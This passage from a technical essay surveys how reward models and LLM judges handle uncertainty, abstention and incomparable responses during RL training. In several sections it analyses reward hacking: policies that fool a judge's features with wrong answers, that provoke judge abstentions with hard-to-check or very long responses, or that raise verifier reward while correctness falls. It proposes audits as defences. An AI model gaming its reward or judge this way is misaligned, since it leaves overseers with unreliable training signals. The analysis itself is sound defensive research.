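Range-GRPO addresses this by recalibrating at every step. Its calibration examples are responses from the initial policy, paired with known correct answers, and an LLM judge reduces each response to five features. A classifier learns to distinguish these features from those of the current policy's responses, and the calibration examples that most resemble the current responses receive more weight. Recalibrating therefore requires no new correct answers. In the toy task, which used word statistics instead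 of the judge's features, the 90% intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time across training.

The reweighting assumes that responses with the same features remain equally likely to be correct. Reward hacking can break this assumption. If the policy learns to produce wrong answers to which the judge assigns the same features as right ones, the old examples will make the new answers look reliable, however they are weighted. Only fresh labels on the policy's current responses would reveal the change. A stronger KL penalty helps by keeping the policy close to responses for which the calibration still holds, but it limits how much the policy can improve.

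### Good but unusual responses

Pessimism can also suppress responses that are better than the familiar ones. In the earlier example, $A$ had a mean of 1.2 and a deviation of 0.4, and $B$ had a mean of 1.0 and a deviation of 0.1. If these estimates are right and the errors are independent, $A$ has a 69% chance of being the better response, yet at $\beta = 0.2$ training favors $B$. Choosing the higher mean would be the best policy if the means and deviations correctly summarized all the evidence, even after a search through thousands of responses. Pessimism protects against errors in that summary, but it makes responses somewhat less original.

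If the uncertainty is epistemic, the penalty can be temporary. Developers can use the same estimates to decide which responses people should label next, as several studies that *RewardUQ* reviews do, or send the most uncertain responses to another judge. With about four times as much relevant data, the deviation of $A$ would fall to about 0.2. If its mean stayed at 1.2, its pessimistic reward would rise from 0.8 to 1.1, and it would overtake $B$.

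If the uncertainty is aleatoric, more labels won't reduce it. Once a variance head has learned that people disagree about the funny retirement toast, the penalty will keep lowering that toast's reward, and the policy will learn to write toasts that nobody minds. Fang and colleagues' result in favor of penalizing variance doesn't settle whether this is desirable. They judged the selected responses by the average score of a single reward model, which doesn't show which people would have preferred the funny toast.

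## Abstention: declining to give a verdict

A pessimistic reward still scores every response, but a judge that can abstain gives no verdict on some pairs, and the developer has to decide what to do with those pairs. In selective judgment, the judge compares every pair, but the developer keeps a verdict only if the judge's confidence in it reaches a threshold.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of pairs on which the judge gives a verdict, and risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right. On the 70 pairs where it is most confident, it gets 63 right, and on the other 30 it gets 17 right. If it abstains on those 30, its coverage falls from 100% to 70% and its risk falls from 20% to 10%.

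The judge now gives 63 correct verdicts instead of 80. The loss of 17 is small, because random guessing would get about 15 of the 30 skipped pairs right. If the judge abstained on 30 pairs at random, its accuracy on the rest would stay around 80%, so the benefit depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer could set the threshold at 90% confidence and hope for 90% accuracy, but language models are often overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold by checking the judge against people:

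1. People judge a set of calibration pairs (500 in the main experiments).
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, the algorithm counts how many of the verdicts that pass it disagree with the human ones.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for bad luck in the sample.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds the permitted risk.

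If $k$ of $n$ verdicts disagree with people, the bound is the largest rate $R$ for which

$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, R) \le k\big) \ge \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. In the example, 7 of the 70 confident verdicts are wrong. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 16%, so these data can guarantee only 84% agreement. To guarantee 90% from 70 verdicts, the judge could get at most three wrong. With 70 errors in 700 verdicts, the bound would fall to 11.6%.

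The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads to low coverage. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on a chat benchmark, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The error still fell to 0.113 when random choices replaced the annotators' choices, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than imitating the annotators.

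They also arrange judges in a cascade, where a small model judges first and the pairs on which it abstains go to a larger one. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that earlier judges left undecided. The table shows the results on Chatbot Arena votes with a target of 85% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
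| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set at 85% confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold calibrated without the upper bound | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade of three judges with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. The cascade did less well on Auto-J, a benchmark whose labels include ties, where it had to abstain on 57% of the pairs to reach 80% agreement.

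Like the conformal guarantee for reward intervals, this one covers only average agreement, and only on pairs that resemble the calibration pairs. When the team tested the cascade on responses from models absent from the calibration set, it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. However, none of those models had been trained against the judge, which would have made the test harder.

### Searching the web before abstaining

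Some abstentions come from a gap in knowledge that a web search could fill. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search for factual questions, where the judge reads a single answer and labels it true or false. If the judge's confidence meets a first threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The judge abstains only if its confidence after the search is below a second threshold.

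With a permitted error rate of 20%, a second prompt containing search results raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions. The search results may not account for all of the gain, because coverage on HotpotQA reached 57% when the second prompt contained none. The paper's text omits this figure and gives the best result without retrieval as 7%.

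The guarantee also applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the team searched many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. Correcting for that search cut coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is very cautious because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same answers. Without it, the average error rate still stayed within the target. Jung and colleagues don't need this correction because they calibrate one judge at a time and divide $\delta$ among the judges.

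Badshah and colleagues note that a judge must be recalibrated whenever the model it judges changes, and a policy in training changes at every update. A judge may also have to abstain more often as the policy improves. On PopQA, another set of questions, the judge gave a verdict on every answer from a model of its own size, but at the same error rate it gave a verdict on only 48% of the answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

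The same team's *SCOPE* (2026) offers this kind of guarantee for comparisons between two responses, and developers can add it to an existing judge without retraining.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cascade while training a policy. A fast pairwise reward model compares the responses to a prompt, and pairs with high uncertainty go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

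The uncertainty is epistemic and based on how far a pair is from the training data. A pair like the two Finnish translations should therefore go to DeepSeek-R1, but a pair like the two random numbers should not.

The policy update needs only the differences between rewards. In a group of $K$ responses, the advantage is a response's average lead over the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d_{ij}$$

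Here $d_{ij}$ is either the reward model's estimate of how much better response $i$ is than response $j$, or a value based on DeepSeek-R1's verdict. A tie counts as zero and a win as $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small assumed chance of error.

To test the routing, the team compared it with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, most uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs |
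|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

On RM-Bench, a harder test, sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% with uncertainty-based routing, compared with 77.1% for random routing. DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing equal numbers of calls slightly overstates the advantage of uncertainty-based routing, but it is still more accurate when the time is equal. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% on RewardBench by sending 24.1% of the pairs, while random routing reached 89.1% by sending 42.5%.

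The effect on the trained policy was much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 28.1% on Arena-Hard when the reward model judged every pair. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 29.8%, and sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. Arena-Hard's margin of error is about three points, so these differences could be due to chance. With fewer calls to DeepSeek-R1, random routing scored 26.5% and 27.7%, both below the score with the reward model alone.

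One possible reason for those low scores is that every win has the same value. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, each win counts as a lead of 4.6, however slight the real difference. Sending a pair to DeepSeek-R1 may therefore change how much the pair counts as well as which response wins.

### Which errors are worth correcting

A router should ideally find the pairs where a better verdict would help most, and these aren't always the pairs where the judge is most likely to be wrong. The expected gain from a perfect second opinion is

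$$P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{average loss when wrong}$$

If a judge has a 50% chance of choosing the worse of two responses that differ in quality by 0.02, the expected gain from correcting any mistake is 0.01. If it has a 20% chance of choosing the worse of two that differ by 0.3, the expected gain is 0.06, so the second pair is a better use of the budget.

Landesberg tested two signals for routing prompts to reference scoring, using a best-of-four task with 500 prompts. A developer could obtain reference scores for a quarter of the prompts. Choosing the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest captured only 5% of the improvement that perfect routing would have made over random choice. When the judge also output a 95% interval for each score, choosing the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%.

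The gap between the top two scores was almost useless because it was zero for 99% of prompts. It might be more informative with a judge that used more distinct scores. Wide intervals predicted more frequent errors and larger losses. Prompts with intervals in the widest fifth had 3.6 times the expected gain of those in the narrowest fifth.

The stated intervals were too narrow, since they contained the reference score only 74% of the time. This doesn't matter for routing, which uses only their order. Scoring each response five times and measuring the spread worked about as well but required five times as many calls. Even the better signals achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

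### What training can do with an abstention

Suppose a judge accepts two responses in a GRPO group, rejects a third and abstains on the fourth. Accepted responses get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0. The table shows how all the advantages change depending on how the fourth response is treated.

| Treatment of the abstention | Accepted responses | Rejected response | Response without a verdict |
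|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it, or give it zero advantage | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Pay a reward of 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pay a reward of 0.5 | 0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Ask a stronger judge, which accepts it | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

Dropping the response is the simplest option, but the policy then learns nothing directly from it. If the judge abstains on the whole group, the developer gets no training signal from the compute used to generate the responses. In reward-model training or DPO, the equivalent is to leave the pair out of the dataset.

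Assigning a fixed reward to an abstention keeps the response in the group but treats the abstention as a verdict. If that reward is 0, training discourages the response as strongly as one the judge rejected, even if the judge abstained because it couldn't follow an excellent proof.

A stronger judge can supply the missing verdict, but this takes time and money. DeepSeek-R1 took about ten times as long as the reward model to judge all of RewardBench. People are slower still, so training must either wait for them or use their verdicts in a later round. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) considers when to accept a verdict, appeal to another verifier or abstain, given a fixed budget for verifier calls.

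Another option is to assign rewards without a verdict. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems without known answers. The system sends the policy's most common answer to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the system can prove the answer, every response that gave it gets a reward of 1. If it can't, it penalizes the most common answer and rewards the others according to their popularity. Suppose five of eight responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, and the system can't prove 12. With the method's penalty constant set to 1, the rewards are −0.23 for 12, 0.49 for 15 and 0.18 for 20.

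This keeps training going and avoids rewarding a popular wrong answer. But a proof can also fail because the system translated the problem badly or ran out of search time, and training then pushes the policy away from a correct answer. Chen and colleagues still report results close to those of training with known answers, so these failures may be rare enough to tolerate.

Some checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that passes its tests may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this case by training on the rejections, which are more trustworthy than the approvals.

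None of these methods corrects a judge that is confidently wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if a verifier accepts some wrong answers, no one can identify them from its records alone. No method that uses only those records can guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without also making right ones rarer. The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline. A developer who sends only uncertain pairs to a stronger judge would miss confident errors, so some of the budget should go to checking confident verdicts.

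### How dropped pairs skew the data

Dropping the pairs on which a judge abstains changes the makeup of the data. Suppose 20% of pairs are in Finnish, and the judge abstains on 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. Finnish pairs then make up only 10% of the remaining data. The developer can correct this by giving the remaining Finnish pairs more weight.

Abstention can also distort the training data in a subtler way, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose long answers beat short ones in 50 of 100 pairs, usually because they contain more relevant facts, which a judge easily notices. Short answers win the other 50, usually because the long answer contains a hidden error. If the judge decides 45 pairs of the first kind and 15 of the second and abstains on the rest, long answers win 75% of the 60 decided pairs. A reward model trained on those pairs would score long answers about 1.1 higher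 on average, when the true average difference is zero. The judge is right on every pair it decides, so a guarantee of agreement would not reveal the problem.

Dropped pairs also tend to be more contentious. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human judgments, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the judge abstained, compared with 90% on the pairs it decided. Removing the contentious pairs makes people's preferences look more uniform than they are. No published experiments seem to have measured how this affects a trained policy.

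### The incentive to provoke abstentions

A fixed reward for abstentions can give the policy a reason to write responses that the judge can't assess. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and an abstention pays $c$. If the policy would win with probability $p$ when the judge gives a verdict, and the judge abstains with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,c = p + q\,(c - p)$$

When $p$ is below $c$, the reward rises with $q$. If $c = 0.5$, a policy with a 30% chance of winning could raise its expected reward to 0.5 by making the judge abstain every time. It might do this with obscure terms, claims that are hard to check or very long answers. For a policy with a 70% chance of winning, the same tactic would lower the reward. The incentive is therefore strongest on prompts the policy handles badly, where it most needs correction.

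Lowering $c$ reduces the range of prompts on which this increases reward, but GRPO can undo much of the benefit. If three responses lose and the judge abstains on the fourth, an abstention reward of 0.1 gives the fourth response an advantage of 1.73, the same as a full win would. Only a reward of zero removes the incentive entirely, but it penalizes good responses that are hard to judge.

Giving abstentions zero advantage doesn't solve the problem either. It is nearly the same as setting $c$ to the average reward of the other responses in the group, so a bad response that makes the judge abstain doesn't get the negative advantage it otherwise would.

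No published experiments seem to have tested whether policies learn to provoke a judge's abstentions. The closest evidence concerns policies that get a reward for answering "I don't know", to which the same algebra applies. As *TIAR* (2026) explains, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, abstaining gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is below 50%.

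In practice, policies don't follow this threshold closely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) kept the rewards for correct and incorrect answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. At −1, the policies answered nearly every question. At −0.9, where abstaining gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of being correct is below 5%, they abstained far more often. Raising the reward further, up to 0, had little additional effect. Adjusting $c$ may therefore change behavior abruptly.

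Such a change may also be hard to reverse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several earlier studies ran into an "abstention trap" or vanishing gradients. Once every response in a GRPO group is an abstention, there is no training signal. A judge's abstentions differ because the policy can't choose them directly and must first discover what provokes them. This should slow the process, but policies often find such weaknesses in reward models during training.

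A random audit can remove both the incentive to confuse the judge and the skew. A person judges a random 10% of the responses on which the judge abstained, each of these verdicts counts ten times, and the developer leaves out the rest. On average, the policy gets the same reward as if the person had judged them all, so it gains nothing by confusing the judge unless it can fool the person too. However, the rewards are noisier. For a response with a 30% chance of winning, the variance is about 14 times as large as with a verdict every time. The method also needs an update that preserves the size of the rewards, which GRPO does not do because it divides by the standard deviation.

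## Incomparability: when no single score fits

A better-informed judge can help when the first judge abstained for lack of knowledge. But the two retirement toasts can be incomparable even to someone who understands both perfectly. A scalar reward model cannot represent incomparability, whatever labels it is trained on.

### The completeness axiom

Completeness is the assumption that for any two options $A$ and $B$,

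$$A \succsim B \quad \text{or} \quad B \succsim A$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". If both statements hold, the options are equal. If only one holds, one option is better.

Every scalar reward satisfies this axiom, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A tie threshold sets how far apart two scores must be before one response counts as better, but the scores themselves are still ordered.

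Completeness is one of the axioms of the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) recount in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that even von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about it. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a theory without this axiom, and argued that forcing a decision on people who cannot choose violates their rationality.

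### The small-improvement test

Suppose a user shares a short story and asks for an opinion. A kind response focuses on what works and mentions the weak ending gently, while a frank one explains why the ending fails. A judge finds neither response better.

One can test whether the two responses are equal by slightly improving one of them, as with the clumsy sentence in the funny toast. If the kind response gains a useful example from the story and the judge still prefers neither, the two were not equal.

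The philosopher Ruth Chang sets out the reasoning in *Hard Choices*, where $A^+$ is a slightly better version of $A$:

1. $A$ is neither better nor worse than $B$.
2. $A^+$ is better than $A$.
3. $A^+$ is not better than $B$.
4. So $A$ and $B$ are not equally good. If they were, $B$ could replace $A$ in step 2, which would contradict step 3.
5. So $A$ is not better than $B$, worse than $B$ or equal to it.

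Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but someone who couldn't choose before may still be unable to.

All the steps must use the same standard. If a judge picks the more encouraging response in one comparison and the more informative response in the next, the test shows nothing.

A single score with a tie threshold can also pass the test. Suppose the kind response scores 0, the frank one 0.2 and the improved kind one 0.5, and gaps below 0.4 count as ties. The improved response then beats the original, and both tie with the frank one.

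Improving both responses rules this out. Suppose a judge clearly prefers $A^+$ to $A$ and $B^+$ to $B$, so that both score gaps exceed the threshold $\epsilon$. Then

$$(r_{A^+} - r_B) + (r_{B^+} - r_A) = (r_{A^+} - r_A) + (r_{B^+} - r_B) > 2\epsilon$$

At least one of the gaps on the left must also exceed $\epsilon$, so $A^+$ must beat $B$ or $B^+$ must beat $A$. If the judge has neither preference, no score with a threshold fits. Similar algebra rules out a model that gives each response an interval and counts overlaps as undecided. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, also argues that intervals cannot capture such cases.

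The judgments have to come from one person. If half of users always want kindness and half always want frankness, the pooled votes show the same pattern even though every user has a complete ranking.

### Four readings of a hard comparison

Philosophers disagree about what makes these comparisons hard. The table applies the main readings to the two responses about the story.

| Reading | What is true of the two responses |
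|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody can tell which |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but they are still comparable |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better |

The ignorance reading is the most serious challenge to the small-improvement test. Very different things are hard to compare, so a judge who finds neither response better may be missing something. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies that people sometimes have authority over the answer. After tasting both coffee and tea, you have little left to discover about which tastes better to you. Chang also imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence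 for this conclusion, so anyone who thinks it is wrong should explain why careful people keep making this mistake.

The reply about authority works well when users judge responses to their own questions, but it is much weaker for most preference data, where annotators judge on behalf of a stranger. An annotator may find the kind and frank responses incomparable only because they don't know what the writer wants.

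Chang's case for parity relies on a chain of small changes. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they aren't equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If one small change can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls being "on a par".

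In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Chang anticipates the objection and argues that the cases are not vague, but Elson thinks this defense fails.

*Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) compares a secure career with an adventurous one. The secure career is better if its salary is high enough and worse if its salary is low enough. In between, there may be a range of salaries with no determinate answer. Broome argues that this range can't have blurred edges. At a blurred upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better but not false that the secure one is. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make the secure career better, so that salary would lie above the range, not on a blurred edge. The range therefore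 either has sharp edges or is vague throughout.

In *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, Carlson (2004) calls the principle behind this argument dubious. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness reading without relying on that principle.

A developer doesn't have to settle this debate. The ignorance reading is the only one under which there is a correct verdict that a reward model could learn from better labels. Under the other three, a label that names a winner or declares the responses equal is inaccurate.

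### Several utilities instead of one

The usual formal alternative to a single score is a set of utilities $u_1, \dots, u_d$. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. If each option scores higher on at least one utility, the two are incomparable. Drago and colleagues trace this representation to Ok (2002), and credit Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) with showing that it can preserve the other axioms of expected utility theory.

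The utilities can be separate criteria, such as kindness and frankness, or different reasonable ways of weighting those criteria. Suppose any weight on kindness between 40% and 60% is reasonable, with the rest on frankness. Checking 40% and 60% is enough, because a response that scores higher than another at both weights also scores higher at every weight in between.

| Response | Kindness | Frankness | Total at 40% kindness | Total at 60% kindness |
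|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Kind | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Kind, slightly improved | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Kind, much improved | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The slightly improved response beats the original kind one under both weightings, but only the much improved response beats the frank one under both. A single score with equal weights would give the kind and frank responses 2.0 each and the slightly improved one 2.2, so the slight improvement would be enough to rank that response above the frank one.

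### Learning from "incomparable" labels

Drago and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human comparisons. An expert compares two sequences of actions and chooses one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Earlier methods usually discarded pairs the expert couldn't decide between. Drago and colleagues instead use the "incomparable" label to learn where the objectives conflict.

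Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the two options, one for each of $d$ objectives. The model gives each label a score:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$$

$$h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta$$

The probability of a label is proportional to $e^h$. The standard deviation is large when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how readily the expert calls two options equal or incomparable. With one objective and no "incomparable" option, the model is Davidson's tie model.

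The table shows the probabilities for two objectives with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Pair | $\delta$ | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical quality | (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| First better on both | (2, 2) | 72.6% | 1.3% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| Kind against frank | (2, −2) | 12.9% | 12.9% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| Slightly improved kind against frank | (2.2, −1.8) | 15.7% | 10.5% | 21.1% | 52.7% |

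The slight improvement hardly changes the chance of an "incomparable" label, as the small-improvement argument requires. But among verdicts with a winner, the improved response wins 60%, the same share it would win against the original kind response. In this model, verdicts with a winner always follow the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the total of all objectives, so the model still implies a complete ranking.

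Drago and colleagues prove two limits on what can be learned from "incomparable" labels. Any model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a loss with more than one local minimum, so training can get stuck in the wrong one. For example, an "incomparable" label fits equally well whether the first response is kinder and the second franker or the reverse, but it fits badly if the two are equal on both. The bound on the resulting error also includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. An algorithm can find the best solution efficiently for two objectives, but whether one can do so for three is an open problem.

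The labels also don't fully determine the objectives. With two objectives, a developer can recover them except for their names and the scale of the conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the same data. The total is always recoverable, so a policy that maximizes the learned total also maximizes the true one. If a policy is trained on other weightings of two learned objectives, there is still a guarantee that no alternative improves one true objective without harming the other. With three objectives, this guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal, and with more than three it guarantees nothing. The work is theoretical and illustrated only with a small grid world.

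### Conflict and indifference in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities and keep the evidence for each option separate. Let $s^+$ be the weighted evidence for $A$ and $s^-$ the weighted evidence for $B$. Two quantities then describe the person's state of mind:

$$r = s^+ + s^- \qquad\qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

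If the total $r$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is high but the difference $\kappa$ is small relative to $r$, the person is in conflict. Flanigan and Si illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either the person's mother or a thousand strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

For the two responses about the story, $s^+$ might be 0.40 and $s^-$ 0.38. For the random numbers 4 and 7, both might be close to zero. In each case $\kappa$ is about zero. A difference between two scalar rewards can show only $\kappa$, so $r$ is needed to tell the hard choice from the trivial one.

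Real people show signs of conflict. Flanigan and Si reanalyzed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found that 18 people showed back-and-forth reasoning, discomfort or other signs of indecision, and that eight did so in at least two of the three choices.

To see what happens when such people have to choose, they simulated a person choosing among five candidates, each with five features. An algorithm asked the person to compare pairs of candidates and tried to learn the weight they gave each feature. It assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, but the simulated person broke deadlocks in one of three other ways. Loss is how much worse the learned rule's choices were, as a share of the range between the best and worst available choices.

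| How the person breaks a deadlock | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favors either candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On most decisions, forcing an answer did little harm. But the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, and the worst mistakes were serious. When people followed their most important priority, the algorithm overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs.

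Letting the simulated person report indecision sharply reduced the number of questions needed to estimate the weights. Flanigan and Si measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights, which can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, an algorithm that used reports of indecision brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices from a person who behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions. Discarding the undecided pairs gave an error of 0.34. The forced-choice algorithm did better only when the thresholds were so high that the person was undecided about almost everything.

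A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. This suggests that a developer can combine the two with little loss when learning one person's weights, but would still need to tell them apart to decide when to consult the user.

The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to real people. The simulated person's choices between candidates are noisy, but they report indifference exactly when the evidence falls below the threshold. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "can't decide" to avoid effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when an algorithm doesn't choose the questions. Reward models also learn from many annotators who each judge different pairs, which is harder than finding five weights for one person.

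### Whether language models notice an open question

To supply "incomparable" labels, LLM judges need to recognize when the available preferences don't settle a comparison. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, all older than today's leading models.

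In one task, the model received a person's ranking of individual items and had to pick which of two bundles the person preferred. Suppose the ranking, from best to worst, is $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$. The bundle of $a$ and $c$ is better than the bundle of $b$ and $d$, because $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ beats $d$. But the ranking doesn't determine whether the bundle of $a$ and $d$ is better than the bundle of $b$ and $c$.

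The models were almost always right when the ranking determined which bundle was better. When it didn't, they recognized this in at most 20% of cases, and in most conditions never. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items, and seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

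The same shortcut distorted the weights in Flanigan and Si's simulation. An LLM judge that decides hard cases by its top criterion without reporting it could teach a reward model to give that criterion too much weight.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In one task, the models saw a list of pairwise preferences and had to determine whether a chain of them connected two items. Claude almost never recognized unconnected items without this option, but all four models were nearly perfect on such pairs once they had it. On pairs connected by a long chain, however, Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to 33% because it often chose the new option when there was an answer. Gemini's accuracy stayed at 100%. A developer who adds a "can't decide" option should therefore also test the judge on pairs with a clear winner.

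A safer design may have the judge compare the responses on one criterion at a time and let a program apply the rule that every criterion must agree. The judge then never has to recognize incomparability, though it can still misjudge a criterion.

### The policy still has to answer

The main objection is practical, since the policy must send the user some response about the story. If it usually sends the kind response, it behaves as though that one were better, so a developer might as well train on a single score from the start.

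The policy has to choose, as the objection says, but it can do so without a ranking, just as someone who can't rank pie and sorbet can still order dessert. With a single score, training may push the policy towards kindness because of a difference that no judge endorsed, which is much the same problem as oversensitivity. But if a developer intends to maximize a fixed total anyway, "incomparable" labels don't change the goal, as Drago and colleagues' model shows. In that case, the labels help only by making the total easier to learn.

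An optimizer can start by removing every response that another one beats. But if it accepts any replacement that isn't worse than the current response, it can move from the slightly improved kind response to the frank one, then to the original kind response, which is worse than where it started. Keeping a record of the responses it has already rejected prevents this.

It can then sample from the responses that remain. In GRPO, a developer could give a reward of 1 to each response that nothing else in the group beats and 0 to the others. If a group contains the improved kind response, its original version and the frank response, their advantages are 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Training then discourages the original without favoring kindness or frankness. Averaging each response's wins and losses would not achieve this, because the frank response would score between the other two.

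This method becomes less informative as the number of criteria grows. If the criteria are independent, on average about 2.7 of eight random responses are unbeaten with two criteria, and about 6.7 with five. Requiring agreement only among reasonable weightings, as in the earlier table, leaves fewer unbeaten responses.

Sampling suits requests where variety is harmless. It is less suitable for decisions like kidney allocation, where people may object if similar patients are treated differently by chance. Some people also care about the overall pattern of decisions, such as whether any group bears a disproportionate share of the harm. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal priorities that concern only this pattern, so a developer has to ask about them directly.

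Asking the user is often the best option in conversation. "Would you like encouragement or a blunt critique?" takes one sentence, and users know things about their own wishes that no annotator does. Asking also helps when the user is torn. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and thereby give themselves a reason to choose it. A policy can't make that commitment for the user. But too many questions are annoying, and an agent that works alone for hours may have nobody to ask.

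The remaining option is a declared tie-breaking rule, such as "when neither response is better, send the franker one." It gives consistent results and needs no extra input. If annotators record the pair as incomparable and the developer applies the rule afterwards, the rule also stays out of the data, unlike NVIDIA's length rule, which annotators applied while labeling. Users can then see the rule and object to it, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels.

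## Disagreement between people: why a split vote is not a tie

When a vote is close because users need different things, a fixed tie-breaking rule can do a lot of harm, though it does little when users would be content with either response.

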